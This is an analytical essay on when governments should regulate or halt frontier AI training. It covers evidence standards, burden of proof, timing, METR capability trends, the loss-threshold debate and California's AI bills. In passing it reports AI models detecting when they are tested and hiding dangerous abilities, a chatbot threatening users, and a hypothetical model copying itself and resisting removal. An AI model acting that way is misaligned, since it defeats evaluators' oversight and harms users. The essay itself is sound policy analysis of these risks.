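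The dilemma is worse for risks that depend on future capabilities. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is now robust evidence about harm from AI-generated media and about cybersecurity vulnerabilities, but for future risks researchers rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. A legislature can ban fake intimate images on the kind of evidence it uses for any other crime, whereas the case for halting frontier training rests mostly on the weaker evidence that researchers have for future risks.

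The UN panel gives several reasons why evidence lags behind the technology. Models may have memorised the answers to public tests. They also score almost perfectly on a growing number of tests, which therefore cannot distinguish a very capable model from a better one. Some models can detect when evaluators are testing them, and could hide a dangerous ability. The panel still considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It recommends harder tests in realistic settings, methods for examining a model's internal workings, and monitoring after release. However, it reports that few organisations have invested enough in the harder tests, and that outsiders would need deeper access to closed models to examine their workings. Its optimism therefore depends on more funding for the tests and on companies granting that access.

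### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) say governments should require this by law. They argue that insisting on strong evidence before any regulation can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, and no law required one. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure, and many have ties to the industry. A policy based only on existing evidence will have the same gaps.

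Casper and colleagues also point to earlier demands of this kind. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer, who opposed action on climate change, called the science "too uncertain to justify drastic action". Casper and colleagues set these remarks beside a 2024 letter in which members of Congress objected to a Californian AI bill, and invite readers to guess which is which. The remarks are strikingly similar, but this proves little about AI, because tobacco and climate change are famous because the danger was real. People probably said much the same about suspected dangers that turned out not to be real.

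A more useful part of the paper is its distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how they work, for example by making them keep records. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they consider it a reason to hurry with process regulation. They list fifteen measures that would produce evidence. For example, governments would set up AI institutes and protect whistleblowers, and developers would have to register frontier models, pay for independent risk assessments, report serious incidents and document how they would shut a model down. In February 2025 they judged that the EU had fully adopted nine, and Britain only one, its AI institute.

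They note that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this, in answer to the objection that it would burden developers. Another objection is that the records would lead to stricter laws. They reply that this would happen only if lawmakers found the records persuasive, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

The argument based on process regulation supports requiring a company to register a large training run. It gives much less support to halting the run, because a halt is the most drastic kind of substantive regulation.

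The work the paper criticised included a 2024 article by Bommasani and sixteen colleagues, who argued that the risks behind any "highly committal policy" should meet "a high evidentiary standard". Casper and colleagues complained that five of the seventeen had not disclosed their ties to AI businesses. Bommasani and a larger group of colleagues developed their case in *Science* in July 2025, and Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* summarises part of it.

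The group first points out that AI policy has no agreed rules on what counts as credible evidence. Health officials usually rely on trials and observational data, while economic officials also accept theory and forecasts. Without agreed rules, hype can easily shape AI policy. The group wants governments to look at marginal risk, which is the danger AI adds beyond what people could already do with tools such as search engines. It also favours funding defences that work whether or not the fears about AI are correct. For example, controls on companies that sell biological materials would hinder anyone trying to make a pathogen, with or without AI.

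In the *Science* article, Bommasani's group acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had exploited uncertainty to prevent regulation. It also recommended several measures similar to those of Casper and colleagues, including testing before release, more disclosure by companies, and legal protection for independent researchers. The two groups still disagree about thresholds based on computing power. Casper and colleagues defend these as an easy way to decide who must file paperwork, whereas Bommasani's group warns against relying on them alone. Bommasani's group also puts more hope in scientific consensus, although it expects agreement to be difficult, and a government that waited for consensus before ordering a halt might never order one.

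The break-even rule explains why the two groups can agree on so much. Suppose registering models would cost $100 million and remove only a thousandth of the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe. Registration would then be worth its cost if the catastrophe had a 1 per cent probability, even without counting the value of the information it provided. A halt that cost a thousand times as much would have to remove a far larger share of the risk to be worthwhile at the same probability, so no single standard of evidence suits both measures.

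### The cost of false alarms

Even a government that follows the break-even rule perfectly will seem to make many mistakes. Suppose it faces twenty separate warnings, each with a 5 per cent chance of being right, and orders a halt each time. On average, nineteen of the warnings will be wrong. The twenty halts cost $2 trillion in total and save $2 trillion on average, because they cut the risk of the one real catastrophe by a fifth. Voters would see the cost of every halt, but if one did prevent a disaster, nobody could easily prove it.

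A halt could also deprive patients of medical benefits. The UN panel reports that AI has helped to screen over 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and has saved thousands from preventable blindness. A halt confined to frontier training would not affect narrow tools like that one, but a hastily drafted law might, and even a careful one would delay any benefits to patients from the next general models. These losses belong in *C*. If officials leave them out, the break-even probability will be too low and the government will halt too readily.

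### Whether worse outcomes need less evidence

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He criticises a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and attend to present harms. Leading AI researchers had warned of the danger, and Price thinks the editors could not have been certain enough to dismiss a risk of that size.

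Price's main example is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the company Thiokol had warned that cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail, and argued for hours against launching. Managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a catastrophic failure in no more than 1 launch in 100,000, but its own engineers thought the real figure was about 1 in 100. For AI that might threaten the whole species, Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. It is unclear what would correspond to a flight for AI, and a risk of 1 in 10 million per model released is very different from the same risk per conversation.

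Price considers the objection that his principle would prohibit almost anything, since someone can always imagine a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging". He replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That reply is fair for now, but it makes the case depend on those estimates as well as on the size of the disaster.

The principle works well as a test of what deserves attention. Investigating a risk costs far less than a halt, so a small probability of a huge loss is enough to justify it. Price does not show that the same probability justifies stopping AI development, because the principle does not include *C* or *r*. *Challenger*'s managers could have removed most of the danger by waiting for warmer weather, but few people believe that a six-month halt would remove as much of the danger from AI. The principle can also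 support both sides. Someone could argue that a halt would let a dictatorship gain permanent control of the most powerful technology in history, and that enormous potential loss would also deserve investigation, even if it seemed unlikely.

### Who bears the burden of proof

When the evidence is weak, the decision often depends on who has to prove their case. Douglas gives the example of courts, which put the burden on the prosecution and let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. She compares them with emergency rooms, which treat many patients who are not having heart attacks as possible cases to avoid sending a real one home. With expert estimates of the risk ranging from 0.1 to 50 per cent, AI training would continue if the government had to prove it dangerous and stop if developers had to prove it safe.

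Price thinks the burden of proof should fall more heavily on those who want to dismiss the danger, because they would do more harm if they were wrong. Another reason to place much of it on developers is that they control the evidence. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies that an engineer's email about a design fault could be used against them in court. If the government has to prove everything, a developer benefits from not looking for problems. The UN panel points out that makers of medicines and aircraft already submit to rigorous independent assessment.

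A sensible division of the burden of proof would require each developer to show that its model meets a stated standard before training or release goes beyond a capability threshold. The government would have to make the case for stopping everyone, including companies that had met the standard. The standard must also be one that a safe model could pass. Nobody can prove that a model will never cause harm, so a law requiring such proof would in effect be a permanent ban.

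### Recognising a standard chosen to suit the answer

According to *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* (2023), people with an interest in delay can "pretty much always find at least one credentialed expert" to support their preferred view, and someone can nearly always make a reasonable case for more data or a different method. The expert may be sincere and even correct, so officials need to examine the standard of proof as well as the argument.

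Scientists and policymakers can begin by asking people to state in advance what would change their minds. An opponent of a halt might promise to support one if two independent laboratories showed that a model could copy itself to outside computers and resist removal. If they show this and the opponent then asks for a third laboratory, the standard was probably never sincere. Vague standards also let people keep asking for more evidence. In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues asked for milestones such as a taxonomy of risks, and Casper and colleagues objected that existing work had arguably met them already. Supporters of a halt should also say what would change their minds. If no test result could persuade them to let training resume, they are not relying on the evidence about current models.

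Policymakers can also check whether the evidence they ask for could exist before the disaster. The members of Congress who opposed the California bill wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. Direct evidence would consist of the casualties themselves, but the members could reasonably have asked for evidence that a model was able to help cause such casualties.

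Some people demand proof only from their opponents. One person dismisses every forecast of an AI catastrophe as speculation, then states as fact that a halt would let China take the lead. Another accepts a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe on expert opinion alone but wants proof that rivals would cheat. An objection to the downsides of acting can also be mistaken for a criticism of the evidence. When the Thiokol engineers advised against launching *Challenger* in the cold, a NASA manager objected to the delay by asking whether they wanted him to wait until April, which had no bearing on whether the seals would hold.

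The clearest sign that people won't let evidence change their position is that they oppose collecting it. A company may argue that nobody has shown its models to be dangerous enough for a halt, and it may be right. But if it also lobbies against independent testing and incident reports, it is asking for proof while helping to prevent anyone from producing it. A campaigner does the same thing by opposing safety tests because a good result might weaken the case for a halt.

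## Working out when a measure must start

A government that has decided that a halt is worth its cost still has to decide when to begin it. The basic calculation is a subtraction:

latest start = expected date of the danger − lead time − margin for error

Lead time is the time between deciding on a measure and the measure taking effect. Suppose forecasters think a model that could escape its developers' control has an even chance of arriving by December 2028 and a one-in-ten chance of arriving by December 2027. A government whose measure took effect in December 2028 would have an even chance of being late. To reduce that chance to one in ten, it would need the measure to take effect twelve months earlier. The table gives the latest start dates for three hypothetical measures.

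| Measure | Lead time | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| New licensing law with a new inspectorate | 24 months | December 2025 |
| New rules under an existing law | 9 months | March 2027 |
| Emergency order under a power already in force | 2 months | October 2027 |

At the end of 2026, this government would be a year late for the licensing law. It could still pass a short law giving a regulator the power to order a halt. That law would cost far less than a halt and would cut the lead time of any later halt to a couple of months.

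Forecasters can estimate the date, and officials, lawyers and inspectors can estimate the lead time. Ministers should choose the margin, because it depends on how much worse it is to be late than early.

A halt may achieve little unless safety researchers have time to use it, yet people often count only the legislative process as lead time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario in which the last model in a period of rapid progress would be about 57 times as dangerous as the regulator's limit allows. Researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times, and each halving would take 2.9 months even with all of the company's computing power, so they would need at least 17 months. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and the 2.9-month figure is an assumption. Still, a halt that began a month before the danger would leave almost no time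 for this work.

### Why a trend does not date a danger

The date is the hardest of the three terms to estimate. Many people look to a trend published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

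If a legislature takes 18 months to pass a law, the time horizon doubles five times in that period, a 32-fold increase. In November, the best public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours. The same increase would raise that to about 860 hours, or five months of full-time work, so a law written with today's models in mind would apply to very different ones.

The result depends heavily on the rate. An earlier estimate by METR (2026), covering 2019 to 2025, was that the time horizon doubled every seven months. At that rate, it would grow only sixfold in 18 months.

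Forecasts based on the trend can also look wrong within weeks. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this was much too cautious, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours. But that estimate had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and the 27 hours reported in November is close to her original forecast. METR had added harder tasks by then, so the figures are not strictly comparable. A government that rewrote its timetable in March might have been reacting mostly to noise.

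Even a perfectly steady trend would not be enough to predict when a danger will arise, because nobody knows how long a task a model must be able to complete before it could escape control. Equal steps on the chart also do not represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

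Most of the tasks also have answers that a computer can check, which makes them easier to train for. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it might not extend to other areas. METR has started to test judgement as well. It asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A model that lacks this kind of judgement would probably be less able to take over AI research, whatever its time horizon.

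*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data OpenAI and Google had published about real work inside the companies. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of the gap may come from tasks that nobody could have completed, and Naam had little data from Anthropic. But a gap that large is a good reason not to treat the trend as a forecast of what models will do in practice.

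However, progress could speed up further if AI does more of the research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

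For a government, the trend is more useful for judging how much could change during a delay than for choosing a date.

### The value of waiting

When the date is uncertain, it can make sense to wait a year for better evidence. Suppose a danger has a 10 per cent chance of being real and would cause a loss of 1,000, in whatever unit the government uses. A measure taken now would cost 60 and remove 80 per cent of the risk.

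If the government never acts, its expected loss is 100. If it acts now, it pays 60 and still has an expected loss of 20, for a total of 80. Acting now is therefore better than never acting, as the break-even rule also implies.

Now suppose that a year of research would settle whether the danger is real. The government would then pay for the measure only in the one case in ten where it was needed. The delay might make the measure less effective, however, because companies would have built more powerful models in the meantime. If the later measure removes a share *s* of the risk, the expected cost of waiting is

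0.1 × [60 + 1,000 × (1 − *s*)] = 106 − 100*s*

This is below 80 only if *s* is above 0.26, so waiting costs less only if the later measure would still remove more than 26 per cent of the risk. The next table also shows what happens if the question is still unresolved after the year and the government takes the measure anyway.

| Share of risk removed after a year | Expected cost if the year settles the question | Expected cost if it settles nothing |
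|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26 | 80 |
| 50% | 56 | 110 |
| 26% | 80 | 134 |
| 10% | 96 | 150 |

If the measure keeps its full effect and the research succeeds, waiting cuts the expected cost from 80 to 26. This is a strong argument for waiting, and people who favour early action sometimes ignore it. But if the year of research settles nothing, the government has at best the same measure as before. If the measure would then remove less than 60 per cent of the risk, taking it would have a higher expected cost than doing nothing, which has an expected cost of 100.

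In practice, research might not settle the question. Suppose the later measure would remove half the risk, and the government would do nothing if the question were still open. Waiting then has a lower expected cost than acting now only if the research has more than a 45 per cent chance of settling the question. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has argued that experts will not settle the key disputes about AI in time. If he is right, the chance may be well below 45 per cent. An adviser who recommends waiting should be able to name the experiment that would settle the question and say when its results are due.

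What companies do during the year also matters. Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) distinguishes learning by doing, in which people learn about a technology by scaling it up, from learning by waiting, in which they learn more as time passes. In the example above, the government waits but the companies do not, so the government may learn that a model is dangerous only after someone has built it. A halt to development avoids that problem but delays the benefits.

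Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, in their model, the best policy is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator caps how much a technology can grow in each period and adjusts the cap as information comes in. This policy gives the best worst-case result whatever the company privately knows, and the regulator has no reason to abandon it later. The model assumes the regulator can always see how advanced the technology is, which is optimistic for AI.

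### Triggers agreed in advance

A government that cannot predict when a danger will arise can tie its measure to a trigger, an observable event or measurement that everyone has agreed will put the measure into effect. The government then does not have to forecast the year in which models become dangerous, but it still has to allow for the measure's lead time.

Suppose experts believed that models would become dangerous at a time horizon of 1,000 hours, an invented figure. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months and a halt that takes two months to impose, the trigger would have to be set at about 680 hours. If the government had to pass a law first, and this took 18 months, the trigger would have to be set at 31 hours, barely above what public models had reached in November 2026. Neither trigger includes a margin for error. A government that prepares its powers early can therefore set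 a higher trigger and will have fewer false alarms.

Technical experts should choose what to measure, because they know which measurements are reliable and how a company might manipulate them. The level that triggers action depends on how much risk is acceptable, so the legislature should set it, after experts have estimated how much risk would remain at 100, 300 or 680 hours. The legislature should also decide in advance what will happen when a model reaches that level, because by then the company will have a lot of money at stake and a strong reason to argue that the measurement was faulty.

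In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) set out three requirements for deciding which uses of computing power a pacing rule should restrict. Cutting the restricted activity must slow AI progress substantially, the rule must still work when companies relabel what they do, and reasonable experts must largely agree on how to apply it. Westover and Sheffield would rather restrict some harmless work than miss work that advances capabilities. A trigger for starting a measure needs much the same qualities.

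### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026, two leading companies disagreed about what to measure. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of a text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. A lower loss means better predictions.

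According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics when their loss had fallen to about 0.76. Pachocki, the chief scientist, suggested that companies adopt common limits on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models' behaviour to an agreed standard.

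On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

Loss has an advantage as a trigger because developers can measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, and use it to forecast how strong the model will be at that point. A regulator could therefore get a warning before the company finished the model and have more time to respond.

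Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and praised loss as a research tool, but he saw serious drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which developers reward a model for good results on tasks such as writing code. The Rupture Brief gives his example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which had almost the same loss, near 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan warned that if governments or companies capped loss alone, developers would do more reinforcement learning instead, which "may be a more dangerous path". Each company also tests its models on its own private code, so a loss of 0.8 at OpenAI does not mean the same as 0.8 at Anthropic.

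OpenAI's history supports the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar loss figures. Nearly all the progress between them came from later training, so a regulator who watched only loss could have missed it.

A cap on loss might still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Among those with the same perplexity, capabilities rose about 52 per cent as fast as among the best open models overall (95 per cent confidence interval: 35 to 75 per cent). If this holds for the leading companies, a cap would at most roughly halve the rate of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially since a cap would push companies to work more on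 the later stages.

Kaplan and Pachocki have fairly similar views on the measure, since Pachocki never proposed relying on loss alone and Kaplan wants to collaborate on shared measures. A regulator could combine their approaches by acting as soon as a model's loss fell to a set level or the finished system reached a set score on tests. Companies would then gain less by moving their effort from one stage of development to the other.

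Choosing the level is harder. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observed that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. If so, nobody can say what loss would be dangerous, and whoever sets the limit will have to leave a wide margin. OpenAI's proposals would apparently leave that decision to the companies. The Rupture Brief notes that Altman and Brockman named no outside verifier or government overseer, although Kaplan raised the idea of placing evaluators inside companies.

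### The first UK lockdown

Britain's early response to the Covid-19 pandemic is a well-documented case of acting too late. The government at first tried to slow the spread of the virus. Its advisers expected the virus to infect 80 per cent of the population, according to The Irish Times' *UK Covid inquiry* (2025), so slowing the spread may have seemed the only realistic aim.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* reports that Britain had too little testing to see how far the virus had spread and that the health department gave misleading assurances. By 13 March 2020 it was clear that there were several times as many cases as officials had estimated and that hospitals might be overwhelmed. The government advised people to keep their distance on 16 March and imposed a lockdown on 23 March.

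The inquiry praised the speed and quality of the work of SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group, but found that ministers had not given it clearly stated objectives. This made the timing much harder to work out. SAGE could estimate how quickly cases would grow under a given policy, but to calculate the latest date a measure could start, it also had to know what ministers were trying to prevent. The date would be different if the aim was to keep hospitals from overflowing than if it was to keep deaths as low as possible.

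Baroness Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, said in her statement on its *Module 2 Report* that the evidence suggested a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July by 48 per cent, or about 23,000. This is roughly what one would expect if infections were doubling every week, because an earlier lockdown would then have started with half as many infections.

The estimate comes from modelling. Many people had begun to stay at home before the law required it, so infections may already have been slowing, in which case an earlier order would have saved fewer lives. The count also stops on 1 July, so it leaves out any deaths that an earlier lockdown would only have postponed until the autumn, and it does not include the harm that an extra week of lockdown might have done. These objections make the figure of 23,000 uncertain, but they give little reason to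 think the delay was harmless.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit depended on making the measures compulsory. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports that the inquiry thought ministers might have avoided a lockdown altogether if they had introduced voluntary steps before 16 March. Instead, they waited for more certainty before taking mild measures and ended up imposing a lockdown, the harshest measure.

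Some of the same governments were late again that autumn. Advisers told the Welsh government on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, but its two-week "firebreak" did not begin until 23 October. Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures. The inquiry found that cases there grew more gradually and that Scotland avoided a nationwide lockdown. Other differences between the nations may have contributed.

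Officials in March 2020 misjudged the current state of the Covid epidemic as well as its future course, and an AI regulator could make the same mistake. Companies have internal models more capable than the ones they sell. If those models were six months ahead, their time horizons would be about three times as long as those of public models, based on METR's trend. The margin for error has to cover this gap too. The comparison with Covid is limited because doctors already knew that the virus killed people, whereas researchers still disagree about whether advanced AI will escape control.

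### Whether to pause early or late

At the end of 2026, people who took the danger from AI seriously still disagreed about whether to pause development soon or only slow it down. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a November follow-up to his September essay. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He would support legislation that included testing, evaluators inside companies and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger new model to improve future ones.

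Anthropic took some smaller steps on its own. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and adopted a 14-day waiting period.

Lifland (2026) replied the next day for the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland welcomed the waiting periods but calculated that they would achieve fairly little. A period of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. If Anthropic kept to its 14 days throughout, that would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. The six-week delay in pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities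 by only two or three days, though Lifland suspects the true figure is slightly higher. These are median results from the group's model, and Lifland describes the uncertainty about the first set as high.

Lifland wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible. It would gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and the two countries could then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume development, but as slowly as they could without losing.

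Gan's model helps to explain when an early pause is better than a late one. During a pause, researchers learn things that make later models safer, but people remain exposed to the models that already exist. The value of one more month of pause is therefore

(safety knowledge gained in the month × danger still ahead) − danger from existing models during the month

A month's pause can reduce risk a lot at the start of a period of rapid progress, when nearly all the danger is still ahead and existing models are fairly safe. Near the end, there is little danger left to prevent, and pausing is itself dangerous. In Gan's scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A 12-month pause at the start, with the freed computing power going to safety research, reduces this to 15 per cent. From about the sixteenth month, a pause would raise the risk.

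The result can reverse in favour of a later pause if researchers learn much more from stronger models, or if what they learn early stops being useful later. Gan took the scenario's main numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgements, so the result does not independently support the group's position.

Some people fear that an early pause would damage the credibility of those who called for it. If nothing visibly dangerous happened during a six-month pause, voters might conclude that the warnings had been false, and a later government would find it harder to order a second pause when the evidence was stronger. This concern is reasonable, but people also stop heeding warnings that lead to no action, and the British experience suggests that early, mild measures can sometimes make harsh ones unnecessary. A government could protect its credibility by saying beforehand what it expected researchers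 to learn during the pause, so that people could judge the pause by what they learned rather than by the absence of a disaster.

Others fear that development would move elsewhere. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leader can pause alone for about 12 months before its rival overtakes it. This largely reflects the model's assumption that catching up takes 12 months, and the real figure could be shorter if researchers or chips moved to the rival country. A leader that can pause for only one year has a strong reason to save that year until safety researchers can make the most of it.

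The disagreement between Amodei and Lifland depends heavily on how much time safety research needs. Lifland thinks Amodei's proposals assume that domestic measures could make the risks very small, whereas the AI Futures Project expects that this would take many years of slower progress. If a year or so is enough, the United States could probably slow down alone, and the main problem is choosing the right year. If it takes many years, no American lead is long enough, and a government that waits for clearer evidence before approaching China will use up time it needs for negotiations.

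## How expert warnings affect when governments act

A government can calculate the latest date for starting a measure, but it will usually act when politics allows. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon studied how this happens. In the late 1970s he held 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in and around the US federal government. He wanted to know why some subjects received serious attention while others that seemed just as important did not.

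### Kingdon's policy windows

Kingdon described three processes that run largely independently. In the first, people come to see a condition as a problem, often because a statistic changes or a disaster happens. In the second, specialists draft proposals, argue about them and abandon most. In the third, elections, the public mood and organised interests change what politicians are willing to do.

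A policy window is a limited period in which a government is unusually likely to adopt a measure. It opens when a new problem or a political change attracts attention, and a measure has its best chance if someone then combines a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political moment. Some windows open predictably, as when a law is due to expire, while others follow an accident. They close when attention moves on, the relevant officials leave, nobody has a proposal ready, or people believe they have dealt with the problem.

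Scientists have the most influence over policy proposals. Kingdon found that presidents, members of Congress and other prominent figures largely decided which problems got attention, while academics, career officials and congressional staff did more to shape the options. Scientists can also help people recognise a problem by measuring it or explaining an accident. This help probably matters more for AI than for transport, because anyone can see a traffic jam but few people can tell whether a model has a hidden ability. Scientists have little control over when political conditions favour action.

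A proposal can wait years for its window. Kingdon described how supporters of public transport presented it as a cure for congestion, then for pollution, and then for the energy shortage, as public concern shifted. An adviser who thinks a government may one day need to halt AI training could prepare in a similar way:

1. Draft the measure as a legal text that names the official who may use it and the companies it covers.
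2. Ask engineers whether inspectors could enforce it, and economists what it would cost.
3. Write a stronger and a weaker version, and decide which provisions matter most if legislators start bargaining.
4. Brief officials and legislators from more than one party while nothing urgent is happening.
5. List the dates on which a window might open, such as a summit or a change of government, and the accidents that could open one without notice.

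### The 2023 letters and the Bletchley summit

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published a letter in which it asked all AI laboratories to pause training more powerful systems for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but did not ask for any particular policy. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

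On 7 June, British prime minister Rishi Sunak announced a summit on AI safety. In October, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the federal government. On 1 and 2 November, 28 countries signed a declaration at Bletchley Park that expressed concern about catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes. No government imposed a pause, and the leading developers kept training larger models.

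Governments would almost certainly have done something about AI in 2023 without either letter. Millions of people were already using ChatGPT, and the EU had proposed its AI Act two years earlier. The UK government had announced a £100 million AI taskforce in April, and Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 24 May, before the extinction statement. The summit announcement came eight days after the statement, but given these earlier steps, the timing is weak evidence that one caused the other.

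The letters more plausibly influenced what the summit was about. Sunak could have devoted it to jobs or discrimination, but several of the scientists and executives who had signed the extinction statement helped make catastrophic risk a respectable subject for heads of government. The letters had much less influence on the remedy. The pause letter did not explain how anyone would verify a pause or what legal power a government could use to order one, so governments had no ready proposal for a halt when they took up the issue.

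It is also unclear how much a pause would have achieved at the time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that the idea "made little sense back then" because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from such weak models. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about safety research, but a pause could also have given governments time to write laws.

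Some measures that governments adopted did not last. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. According to MeriTalk, the declaration from the 2026 AI summit in New Delhi stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", which matched the Trump administration's position.

### California's two bills

In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to regulate AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Leading scientists took opposite sides. Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell supported it. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist known for her work on image recognition, argued that it would harm academic research and small developers. LeCun and the AI researcher Andrew Ng also opposed it.

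The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security. Casper and colleagues quote his demand that regulation be based on "empirical evidence and science". Eminent scientists had taken both sides, so he could have defended either signing or vetoing the bill as scientific. Technology companies had also lobbied hard against the bill, and it is unclear from the veto how much the lobbying or the scientists' views influenced him.

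Newsom then asked Li and two other experts, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a working group. Its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, was published on 17 June 2025. It recommended more transparency from developers, whistleblower protections, third-party assessments and a system for reporting incidents, but took no position on any particular bill. In July Wiener expanded a narrower bill, SB 53, to include several of these ideas. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto.

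| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan, with a published version | Required | Required |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Report of a serious incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
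| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |

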